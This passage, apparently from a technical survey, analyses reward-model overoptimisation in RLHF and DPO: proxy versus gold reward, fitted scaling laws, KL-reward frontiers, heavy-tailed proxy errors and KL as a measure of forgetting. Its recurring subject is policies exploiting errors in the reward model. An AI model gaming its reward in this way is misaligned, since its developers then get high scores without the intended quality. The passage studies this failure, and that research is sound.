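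| β | Proxy reward | Gold reward | KL (nats) | Highest gold reward at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 0.25 | 1.70 | −0.45 | 3.07 | 1.00 |

At first, most of the added probability goes to good responses, because they are 20 times as common as flawed ones. But optimising the proxy multiplies the odds of a flawed response against a good one by exp(1/β). At β = 0.25 this factor is 55, and 72% of the policy's responses are flawed. As β decreases, the proxy reward keeps rising, while the gold reward peaks near β = 0.7 and then falls below its starting value.

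A test on the reference model's own responses would barely detect the problem. The proxy misranks a random pair of these responses only when exactly one is flawed, which happens in 2% of pairs.

Gold reward can keep rising even when the proxy has errors. Suppose the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, where the gold reward and the noise are Gaussian with standard deviations σ and τ. The optimal policy for the proxy then gains σ²/√(σ² + τ²) · √(2 · KL) in gold reward, which keeps rising as KL grows. The noise only reduces the gold gain to a fixed fraction, σ²/(σ² + τ²), of the proxy gain. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes theoretical work by Khalaf and others in which gold reward can also fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

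### A formula for the lost gold reward

Write g for the gold reward, r for the proxy and δ = r − g for the proxy's error. Let π*_β be the optimal policy for the gold reward and π_β the optimal policy for the proxy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive the gold reward that is lost by optimising the proxy:

E_{π*_β}[g] − E_{π_β}[g] = Cov_{π_ref} ( g, w · (1 − v) )

w = exp(g/β) / E_{π_ref}[exp(g/β)]

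v = exp(δ/β) / E_{π*_β}[exp(δ/β)]

The gold-optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor w, and the proxy's error multiplies the result by a further factor v. Optimising the proxy produces a response too often when v is above 1 and not often enough when v is below 1.

In the example at β = 0.5, the gold-optimal policy gives good responses 65.1% of the time and flawed ones 0.06% of the time. The error δ is 3 for flawed responses and 0 for the rest, so exp(δ/β) is 403 for flawed responses and 1 for the rest. Dividing by its average under the gold-optimal policy, 1.24, gives v = 325 for flawed responses and 0.81 for the rest. Multiplying the gold-optimal probabilities by v raises flawed responses to 19.4% and reduces good ones to 52.5%, which lowers the gold reward from 0.65 to 0.33. Of the 0.32 lost, 0.19 comes from the extra flawed responses and 0.13 from the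 good ones they displaced.

The quantity w · (1 − v) has mean zero under the reference model, so the loss also equals −Cov_{π*_β}(g, v). Overrating bad responses lowers the gold reward, but the loss can be negative when the proxy overrates good ones. For example, if the proxy is exactly twice the gold reward, its optimal policy at β is the gold-optimal policy at β/2, which has higher gold reward and higher KL.

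That policy is no more efficient, because both policies lie on the optimal curve for gold reward. The formula compares policies at equal β, while a reward–KL plot compares them at equal KL. In the example, the loss at β = 0.5 is 0.32, but the gap to the gold-optimal curve is 0.45 at the proxy-optimal policy's KL of 0.79 nats.

The loss cannot exceed the range of the gold reward. In the example, it is 0.07 at β = 1 and 1.39 at β = 0.25, and it approaches 2 as β approaches zero. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the proxy's impact as growing exponentially as β falls, which is true of exp(δ/β) but not of the loss.

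### The first systematic measurement

Tracing a whole curve with human judgements, the natural gold reward, would take a great many of them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judges. Their gold model, from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, had 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold reward as preferred. They held back 10% of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

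They then optimised each proxy with PPO or best-of-n and scored the results with both reward models. The main policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human-written answers. They shifted all rewards so that the reference model's average reward was zero, and scaled the gold reward to a variance of 1.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a description of a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned an answer about a pothole, with a gold reward of 0.55, higher than the sponge's, so the gold model makes mistakes too. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from this particular gold model, and Gao and colleagues list the further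 gap between labels and what people really want as its main limitation.

### The fitted curves

Averaged over many prompts, the gold reward followed simple curves. With d = √KL, the fitted gains over the reference model were

best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b are fitted separately for each method. The paper calls them α and β, but they are unrelated to the KL coefficient. Roughly, a describes the initial benefit of optimisation and b describes how strongly overoptimisation reduces it.

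The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b), and returns to zero at four times the peak's KL. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at 7.4 times the peak's KL. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it is unreliable for very small changes to the policy. Gao and colleagues kept this form because an alternative with a finite slope extrapolated much worse.

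"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" chose its best-of-n formula for the gold reward using data up to n = 1,000, or a KL of about 6 nats, and then tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence for it than a good fit to the data used to choose it. The paper found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

Overoptimisation was weaker with larger proxies. For best-of-n, a and b both changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy's number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, a single value of a worked for every size, and only b fell as the proxy grew. A lower b makes the peak higher and moves it to a larger KL. For example, if a/b rises from 2 to 2.5, the KL at the peak grows by a factor of 2.7.

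More preference data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Four times as much new data improved the gold reward substantially, but repeating the same data four times made no difference.

Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for a 6-billion-parameter policy as for the 1.2-billion-parameter one, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started from a higher gold reward.

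Gao and colleagues link the constants a and b to two kinds of error in the proxy. Random noise lowers a below the slope of the proxy reward, as in the Gaussian example. They attribute b mainly to the proxy failing on responses unlike its training data. This reading is plausible, but the fit alone cannot separate the two causes, since other errors could produce the same curve.

### Reinforcement learning used more KL than best-of-n

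At equal KL, reinforcement learning raised gold reward less than best-of-n did and also overoptimised less. It needed far more KL to reach its peak gold reward. Gao and colleagues calculated the KL of best-of-n with the usual formula, which can only overstate it, so measurement error does not explain the difference.

They suggest that best-of-n searches close to the reference model, with KL growing roughly as log n, whereas each reinforcement-learning step starts from the policy the previous step produced. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Nothing in these PPO runs discouraged changes that earn no reward either, such as settling on one wording among many equally good ones.

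The two methods look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward instead of KL. On that plot, reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between the two rewards but reaches a higher gold peak. A developer who cares only about the highest gold reward might therefore prefer reinforcement learning, while best-of-n is the better choice for a small KL budget. A KL limit tuned for best-of-n would stop reinforcement learning too early.

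### A KL penalty improved the proxy frontier but not the gold one

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty in PPO, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. The penalty increased the proxy reward at a given KL but did not change the gold reward at that KL. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a lower KL on the same gold curve, much like stopping the run early.

The penalised version would look better on a proxy plot. The two versions tie on the gold plot, so the extra proxy reward came from responses that the proxy scored too highly. The penalty still limits overoptimisation if it keeps the policy from passing the gold peak, but in this experiment a developer could have achieved the same by saving checkpoints and choosing one from before the peak.

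The finding may not hold for other algorithms or settings. Gao and colleagues warn that it could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's defaults. PPO's clipping already slows the policy's movement, and this seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, for reasons they could not explain.

### DPO and related methods

DPO can also overoptimise. Its loss depends only on the log-ratios of responses in the dataset, so it does not directly control how much probability moves to other responses.

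In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect for DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β. Instead of a gold reward, they used the win rate against the dataset's summaries, as judged by GPT-4.

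For all three methods, win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. With weak regularisation, it often peaked after a quarter of an epoch. The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimised almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO hardly overoptimised. IPO also ended at a lower KL than the other methods for the same β, which may explain part of its advantage. *Generalized Preference Optimization* compared several such losses and found that they reached similar peak performance at similar KLs.

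The formula d · (a − b · log d) fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, which is the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. These data support a curve in √KL that rises and then falls, but they do not show which of the two formulas is right.

Length is an obvious possible cause of the decline, because DPO tends to learn that longer responses are better. Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction when training the 2.8-billion-parameter model. This changed the frontier and lowered win rate at low KL, but win rate still peaked and then fell, and the decline may even have been worse. The policy must therefore have been exploiting other features as well.

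They also checked whether they could find the peak from training statistics. For a given model size, neither the policy's loss nor its accuracy at ranking pairs of responses predicted its win rate, so finding the peak requires evaluating the checkpoints separately.

### Compare algorithms by win rate at equal KL

Tang and colleagues used a gold measure from the start when they compared online and offline training. Their gold model was an 11-billion-parameter preference model, which they used to relabel each dataset and later to judge the policies. The offline algorithm trained directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online algorithm, they used the same pairs to train a proxy preference model, then used the proxy to judge new responses during training. Both algorithms used the IPO loss, and the policy and the proxy each had 770 million parameters. They measured the win rate against a policy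 trained online with the gold model itself.

Both algorithms' scores rose and then fell on all four datasets, and the online algorithm reached a higher peak on each. The online algorithm had no extra human labels, so its advantage must come from how it used the same information. To test whether the advantage came from training on a wider variety of responses, Tang and colleagues saved everything the online run generated, shuffled it and trained the offline algorithm on it. This closed most of the gap on one dataset but made little difference on the other three. Training offline on responses from the final online policy did not help either.

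They also found that the proxy became less accurate on the online policy's responses during training, as the policy moved away from the proxy's training data. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) suggests a different explanation for the online advantage, which is that offline methods overoptimise more because they regularise the policy only on old data.

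Wu and colleagues compared the highest-reward checkpoints of each algorithm head to head on dialogue. Online DPO had slightly more proxy reward than P3O and considerably more KL. DPO won 49.5% of comparisons when judged by proxy reward, but only 45.4% when judged by GPT-4. They concluded that proxy win rates must be adjusted for KL to agree with GPT-4's. The size of the adjustment will depend on the proxy and the task, so this 4.1-point difference can't be used as a general correction. Scoring both policies with the gold measure at the same KL makes the adjustment unnecessary.

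Updating the reference model during training can also change the gold frontier. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) trained policies with DPO, IPO and the related method KTO. They either blended the current policy into the reference model at every step or replaced the reference model with the current policy at regular intervals. They still measured KL from the original model. At the same KL, policies trained with these updates scored higher on qualities such as correctness and helpfulness than policies trained with a fixed reference model.

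The equal-KL evidence comes from a 2.8-billion-parameter model whose quality was scored on 150 provocative prompts. Results also depended on the update rate. On summarisation, the DPO version with a blending weight of 0.6 won 46.6% of comparisons against ordinary DPO and lost 41.2%, but with a weight of 0.8 it lost 75.4%. A moving reference cannot raise the optimal curve, but it can raise the gold frontier if the resulting policy relies less on the proxy's errors.

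### Separate optimiser error from reward error

A policy trained on a proxy can have a disappointing gold reward because the algorithm optimised the proxy inefficiently or because the proxy rewarded the wrong responses. Comparing the policy with the optimal curve for gold reward does not separate these causes. That curve shows what a policy could achieve if it were trained on the gold reward itself, so even a perfect optimiser of the proxy will usually fall below it.

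The missing piece is the gold reward of the proxy-optimal policies, plotted against their KL. One pool of responses from the reference model, scored by both reward models, is enough to estimate all the curves:

1. Weight the responses by exp(r/β) and average the proxy reward. This gives the optimal curve for the proxy.
2. Keep the same weights and average the gold reward. This shows what perfect optimisation of the proxy does to the gold reward.
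3. Weight the responses by exp(g/β) instead and average the gold reward. This gives the optimal curve for the gold reward.

The KL estimate must use the same reward as the weights. Monteiro Paes and colleagues provide an estimator for step 2, but they define it with the reward in the weights labeled gold and the other labeled the proxy, so the labels need to be swapped here.

At a given KL, the gap between the curves from steps 2 and 3 is the cost of the proxy's errors. The trained policy's distance below the curve from step 1 measures how inefficiently it optimised the proxy. In the earlier example, suppose a trained policy has the same mix of good, ordinary and flawed responses as the proxy-optimal policy at β = 0.7, but has also become more uniform in its wording, which adds 0.44 nats. Three policies then have a KL of 0.79 nats:

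| Policy | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-optimal | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Proxy-optimal | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| Trained, with uniform wording | 0.66 | 0.37 |

The trained policy falls about a quarter of a point below the proxy's optimal curve, so it is inefficient. Yet it has slightly more gold reward than the proxy-optimal policy, because its KL came from changes in wording rather than from a shift toward flawed responses. Replacing the algorithm with a perfect one would lower the gold reward by 0.04, but correcting the proxy as well would raise it by 0.41.

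A better optimiser is useful only while the curve from step 2 is still rising. Once the curve has passed its peak, the developer should reduce the KL or improve the reward model. The example also shows why being slower to overoptimise, as PPO was in Gao and colleagues' experiment, is not necessarily an advantage. An algorithm that wastes KL will reach the gold peak at a higher KL even if it exploits the proxy's errors just as much.

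*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* applied the weighting in step 2 to 8,192 responses for each of 128 prompts. A pool of that size cannot be used to measure KLs above 9 nats. If the pool lacks rare responses that the proxy overrates, the estimated gold curve can keep rising where the true curve falls.

At higher KL, a useful control is to train the same algorithm directly on the gold reward. Errors in the proxy can't affect this run, so if its gold reward stays well below that of best-of-n using the gold reward at the same KL, the algorithm is inefficient. If this run does well and the proxy-trained run does not, the proxy is the likelier cause. The control run should be used only for diagnosis, because gold reward is not an independent measure of a model trained on it.

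### Whether better reward models raise the gold peak

The same 2026 paper measured how the gold peak depends on the amount of preference data. A 70-billion-parameter gold model compared responses from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. The peak gain grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. The same pattern held in one test where added noise changed about a third of the gold model's labels.

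Returns to data are therefore slow. The paper's theory suggests letting the KL budget grow with log M. Its upper bound allows 2.3 more nats for every tenfold increase in data, while the construction it uses to show what is achievable supports about half that. The exact formula is less certain, because log M fitted almost as well as √(log M) for the smallest proxy (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), although the square root fitted better for the larger proxies. The experiments used best-of-n and reweighted samples, so they did not test whether trained policies follow the same law.

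Developers can also collect new comparisons on the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve to predict the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and the constants stay the same, the total gain is

k · (d/k) · (a − b · log(d/k)) = d · (a − b · log d + b · log k)

Over the same distance, k rounds gain b · d · log k more than a single round. The second round adds 0.69 times b · d, the third 0.41 and the fourth 0.29.

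In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, mostly 70-million-parameter proxies and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The gold frontier improved with every round, but the gains diminished after about three. The first round's policies had negative gold reward beyond about 200 nats of KL, while policies from later rounds of the main methods stayed positive. The best approach was to train each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds and to restart the policy from the reference model.

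The diminishing gains resemble the prediction, but the prediction assumes that each round continues from the last, and restarting breaks that assumption. Continuing from the previous policy gave Wolf and colleagues their worst results. Each round ran for 6,000 steps, so the policy overoptimised before the next reward model could correct it, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The formula applies to short rounds that stop well before gold reward peaks.

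Averaging several reward models is another way to reduce errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, at a fixed β, averaging n independently trained reward models shrinks the expected loss of gold reward at least as fast as 1/√n. The theorem assumes that the models' errors average out to zero for every response. If the models all overrate the same flawed responses, averaging does not help.

Wolf and colleagues found that averaging the reward models from successive rounds worked about as well as using only the latest one. By the fourth round, with proxies of 160 million parameters, averaging the models and optimising the lowest of their scores both came close to the result of pooling all the data. These models learned from different rounds of data, so they were not the independent copies that the theorem requires.

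A reward model that is more accurate on a fixed test set may still produce a worse policy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to judge pairs of stories and used them as proxy judges in online DPO. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge more often than judges that answered immediately. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the judges that answered immediately produced policies with higher peak gold ratings.

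With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the policy's gold Elo rating, based on wins and losses, peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. With the corresponding immediate judge, it peaked at 961. The gold judge also answered without reasoning and was trained like the immediate judges, so it may share some of their preferences. A smaller check with a different judge was inconclusive. Raychev and colleagues tracked the ratings over training steps, so the experiment does not show whether the two kinds of judge would rank the same way at equal KL.

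## Check whether KL is the right cost to plot

A reward–KL plot uses KL from the reference model as a stand-in for the downsides of alignment. In practice, these are lost abilities, less varied answers, exploited faults in the reward model, and computing time. KL belongs on the horizontal axis only if it tracks the downsides a developer cares about. Most of the evidence concerns lost abilities.

### KL as a predictor of forgetting

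Training a model on a new task can damage its earlier abilities, which researchers call forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. On each task they compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which imitates supplied answers, with reinforcement learning that used a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. For the language models, they measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of common sense, instruction following and programming.

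At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning forgot much less. To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues built a problem small enough to train about 500 times per method. They trained a small network to label images of digits and clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. A label counted as correct if it was even for an even digit or odd for an odd one, so many different policies were perfectly accurate. When they plotted the accuracy lost on clothing against KL, the runs from both methods fell on a single curve. A quadratic in KL explained 96% of the variance, while changes in the network's weights explained at most 58% and changes in its activations at most 55%. In the language-model experiments, the quadratic in KL explained 71%.

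They also ran SFT on the perfectly accurate labels that were closest to the original model. This version forgot even less than reinforcement learning. This result is better evidence than the correlation, because the experiment changed the target distribution and kept the training method the same.

The KL in these fits is KL(π_ref ‖ π), measured on prompts from the new task. A reward–KL plot uses KL(π ‖ π_ref), which explained 93% of the variance in the small problem. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) notes the same mismatch in this line of research, where the theory uses KL(π ‖ π_ref) and the measurements of forgetting mostly use KL(π_ref ‖ π).

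The two directions can differ greatly when training nearly eliminates a kind of answer. Suppose the reference model gives that answer 5% of the time, and training reduces this to one time in a million. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is then 0.05 nats and KL(π_ref ‖ π) is 0.49 nats. If training reduces it further, to one in a trillion, the first stays at 0.05 and the second rises to 1.18. *ARMOR* (2026) measured both directions after 100 steps of continued training with different penalties. A larger β sharply reduced KL(π ‖ π_ref) but had much less effect on KL(π_ref ‖ π). So a policy further to the left on the plot hasn't necessarily forgotten less.

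### Replications and counterexamples

Two papers found more forgetting in models that drifted further from their starting point. In *GFT* (2026), SFT moved a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model furthest and caused the most forgetting, while GRPO caused little drift or forgetting. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned aligned models on school mathematics problems with a wide range of settings. The models' safety and helpfulness rewards fell as KL grew, though less in larger models. Most runs stayed below 0.3 nats per token, or 60 nats over a 200-token response.

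Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a weaker relationship. They trained models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown), and measured the average accuracy lost on other tasks. Their SFT runs imitated a 70-billion-parameter model, and their "Self-SFT" runs imitated the starting model's own correct answers. Each cell below gives KL(π_ref ‖ π), followed by the percentage points lost:

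| Model | New task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | IFEval | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MMLU | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Countdown | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1,254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | IFEval | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | MMLU | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Countdown | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

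GRPO has the lowest KL and the least forgetting in every row, as *RL's Razor* predicts. But the prediction fails for the two kinds of SFT, since the run with the larger KL forgot less in four of six rows. KL values also aren't comparable across tasks. Llama's GRPO run on Countdown had a KL of 70.6 nats and lost nothing, while Qwen's Self-SFT run on MMLU had a KL of 3.0 nats and lost 14 points. Across all models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52. Chen and colleagues estimated each KL from only 100 examples, so noise may explain some of the exceptions.

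*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports eight such correlations, ranging from −0.55 to +0.54, across two models, two sets of new documents and two benchmarks. Each is calculated from only six data points, so it would need a magnitude above 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The results therefore neither confirm nor refute the link.

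*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct counterexample. The paper's reinforcement-learning model had a larger KL from the original model than its SFT model did, yet kept more of its earlier abilities. It also kept 68% of the original model's circuit for the task (the attention heads that produce its answers), compared with 52% for the SFT model. The comparison covers a single 3-billion-parameter model, and the reinforcement learning started from the SFT model, so the two runs are not independent alternatives.

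Overall, the evidence supports using KL as a rough guide when the differences are large, such as between SFT and reinforcement learning. Algorithms on a reward–KL plot usually differ by much less, and KL is an unreliable guide to differences that small.

### Equal KL, different losses

Suppose half of the evaluation prompts ask for code and half ask for arithmetic, and the reference model answers 80% of each correctly. One policy drops to 40% on code and stays at 80% on arithmetic, and another does the reverse. Both have an average KL of 0.19 nats, so the average doesn't show which skill got worse. A third policy that answers everything correctly has a KL of at least 0.22 nats, which is higher than either of the policies that got worse.

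Real losses are just as uneven. In the context-distillation paper, ordinary fine-tuning on synthetic news articles taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct new facts but lowered its scores by 25 points on mathematics, 15 on instruction following and 9 on programming. Its scores on four other benchmarks each fell by less than 5 points. The model lost the most on abilities it had gained in post-training. For three of the four models tested, the correlation between the earlier gain on a benchmark and the later loss was between 0.83 and 0.98.

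The choice of prompts matters as well. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that KL on the new task can stand in for forgetting only if the old and new prompts are similar. They prove a bound that uses prompts from the old task instead. If rewards on that task span a range B, the expected reward changes by at most

B · √( KL(π_old ‖ π) / 2 )

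where π_old is the policy before the new training and KL is for whole responses. To guarantee a loss of no more than 10 percentage points of accuracy, KL must be at most 0.02 nats. At 2 nats the bound reaches 100 points and guarantees nothing. Policies on a typical reward–KL plot are well beyond that, so any link between their KL and forgetting is a matter of observation.

### Unlimited proxy reward at almost no KL

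Developers also use KL to limit how far a policy can exploit errors in the reward model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail completely if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the size of the error grows.

Their construction raises the probability that the proxy reward exceeds a high threshold t. The relative probabilities of responses above the threshold stay the same, and so do those of responses below it. For example, suppose the proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference model, for any t above 1, and the policy raises this probability to 1/√t. The average proxy reward of responses above the threshold is 1.5t.

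| Threshold t | Reference probability above t | Policy probability above t | Gain in proxy reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 15 | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.01 | 150 | 0.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001 | 1,500 | 0.034 |
| 100,000,000 | 10⁻²⁴ | 0.0001 | 15,000 | 0.0045 |

Each row has ten times the proxy gain of the row above and a much smaller KL. The policy produces the extreme responses less often in each row, but their rewards grow faster than their probability falls. Their log-ratio grows only with the logarithm of t, so their contribution to KL shrinks towards zero. If these responses are no better than average and their high proxy rewards are scoring errors, the gold reward doesn't change. With Gaussian rewards, by contrast, a gain of 15 standard deviations would need a KL of at least 112.5 nats.

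For such a reward, the optimal curve is infinitely high at every KL above zero. A real model's curve is finite but could be extremely steep. The curve estimated from samples would not show this, because a pool of 10,000 responses has a 1% chance of containing one above even the lowest threshold in the table.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were approximately normal. They also searched, though not exhaustively, for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that returned the best one they found 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in reward. They warn that future reward sources could have heavier tails, as financial returns do. Capping the reward removes heavy tails, but it introduces error if the extreme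 rewards are real.

The theorem shows only that these policies exist. Training may never find them, since the policy learns from responses it produces. Light tails alone don't guarantee safety either. If the gold reward has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it, the optimal policy's gold reward rises without limit as β falls. But Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall in their experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the errors depended on the gold reward, as in the earlier example where the proxy overrated flawed responses.

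### Other horizontal axes

Changing the axis can reverse a comparison. The table compares best-of-100 with the policy that reaches the same reward at the lowest KL, assuming Gaussian rewards and responses that are individually very improbable:

| Measure of cost | Best-of-100 | Lowest-KL policy |
|---|---|---|
| KL(π ‖ π_ref) | 3.6 nats | 3.1 nats |
| KL(π_ref ‖ π) | 94 nats | 3.1 nats |
| Chi-squared divergence | 49 | about 540 |
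| Responses generated per answer | 100 | 1, after training |

The two policies are close on the usual axis, KL(π ‖ π_ref). KL(π_ref ‖ π) is very large for best-of-100, because best-of-100 almost never returns a response from the lower half of the reference model's range. It is infinite for any policy that never gives a wrong answer if the reference model sometimes does. This axis suits a developer who wants to keep everything the reference model can do, but not one who wants to eliminate some of it.

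Best-of-100 looks better if drift is measured by chi-squared divergence instead. This is the average of (π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)² over the reference model's responses, so it rises steeply when a policy makes a rare response common. Across the four rows of the heavy-tailed example, it grows from 10⁴ to 10¹⁶ while KL shrinks. No policy can gain more than σ√χ² in reward, where σ is the reward's standard deviation under the reference model. Unlike the square-root bound for KL, this limit holds for any reward with a finite variance.

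*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses chi-squared divergence to bound the gold reward when the proxy is only correlated with it. For a single prompt, measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference model and let ρ be their correlation. The gold reward is then ρ times the proxy plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy, and a policy can shift the remainder's average by at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²). Therefore

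gold gain ≥ ρ · (proxy gain) − √( (1 − ρ²) · χ² )

If the proxy and gold rewards have a correlation of ρ = 0.9, a proxy gain of 1 standard deviation at a chi-squared divergence of 1.5 guarantees that the gold reward rises by at least 0.37 standard deviations. KL provides no such guarantee. But chi-squared divergence is very hard to estimate. If log-ratios are Gaussian, it equals exp(2 · KL) − 1, or about 485 million at 10 nats, and nearly all of that comes from responses too rare to appear in a sample.

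A developer worried about forgetting can measure it directly by plotting the loss on held-out tasks. One version of this axis uses text generated by the reference model. The policy's average loss on that text is KL(π_ref ‖ π) plus a constant, the reference model's own loss. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) notes that training on such text amounts, on average, to minimising this KL. The same saved text works for every policy, so measuring this loss takes little compute.

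Benchmark accuracy is easier to interpret than KL but noisier. HumanEval, a common programming test, has 164 problems, so a score near 79% has a standard error of about 3 points. Benchmark accuracy also doesn't measure untested abilities. It has no useful optimal curve either, because an unrestricted policy could learn the new task perfectly and copy the reference model everywhere else. Forgetting happens because one network has to do both with shared parameters.

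Response diversity is another option, and for reasoning models a common measure is the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts. Suppose the reference model solves every problem in a set 10% of the time, and two trained policies both have an average pass rate of 50%. The first solves each problem half the time, while the second always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. With 64 attempts per problem, the reference model would solve 99.9% of the problems and the first policy nearly all of them, but the second would still solve only half. The first policy can be reached with 0.51 nats of KL and the second requires at least 1.20, but the higher KL doesn't show that the second policy has stopped solving half of the problems.

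### Efficient in KL, expensive to run

Best-of-n is the clearest example of a method whose inference compute KL doesn't reflect. Moving from best-of-4 to best-of-10,000 adds less than 8 nats of KL, which is not unusual for a trained policy. But the model must generate 2,500 times as many responses for each answer, and the reward model must score them all. On a graph of reward against the logarithm of inference compute, the best-of-n curve would rise slowly to the right, while every trained policy would be at the far left.

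Training uses computation too, so the better choice depends on how many answers the model will give. Suppose a training run uses as much computation as generating and scoring 10 million responses, and produces a policy that matches best-of-100. Each answer from the trained policy saves generating and scoring 99 responses, so training uses less computation overall after about 101,000 answers. Best-of-n is therefore more efficient for a small experiment but less efficient for a popular product. A fair comparison requires the expected number of answers, which a reward–KL plot doesn't show.

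### Reasoning training without a KL penalty

Many developers of reasoning models no longer penalize KL. DAPO, a widely used refinement of GRPO, removes the penalty, and so does the related GSPO. According to Dymetman, advocates of this change consider the penalty too conservative for long chains of reasoning. Some developers remove it to save memory. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on a science and mathematics model, explains that its two GPUs could not hold both the policy and the reference model.

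Removing the KL penalty leaves the optimal curve where it was but changes what a gap below it means. Without the penalty, all policies with perfect accuracy are equally good by the training objective, so a policy far below the curve may still do its task well. The gap shows how much farther the policy moved from the reference model than its accuracy required.

For reasoning models, that unnecessary movement can make up most of the measured KL. By the pass-rate formula, raising accuracy from 30% to 70% requires only 0.34 nats, but a drift of just 0.002 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over a 10,000-token answer. The optimal curve would then be squeezed against the left edge of the plot, and the vertical gap would not be very informative. One could still compare two algorithms' KL at equal accuracy, or check whether a run's KL keeps rising after its accuracy has levelled off.

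Shenfeld and colleagues made the first kind of comparison on chemistry questions. GRPO without a penalty matched SFT's accuracy with a much smaller KL, as did a simpler algorithm that trains only on the policy's own correct answers. A method that learned from fixed sets of right and wrong answers moved as far from the reference model as SFT did. They conclude that the advantage comes from training on the policy's own responses, and the ablations of Chen and colleagues also suggest this.

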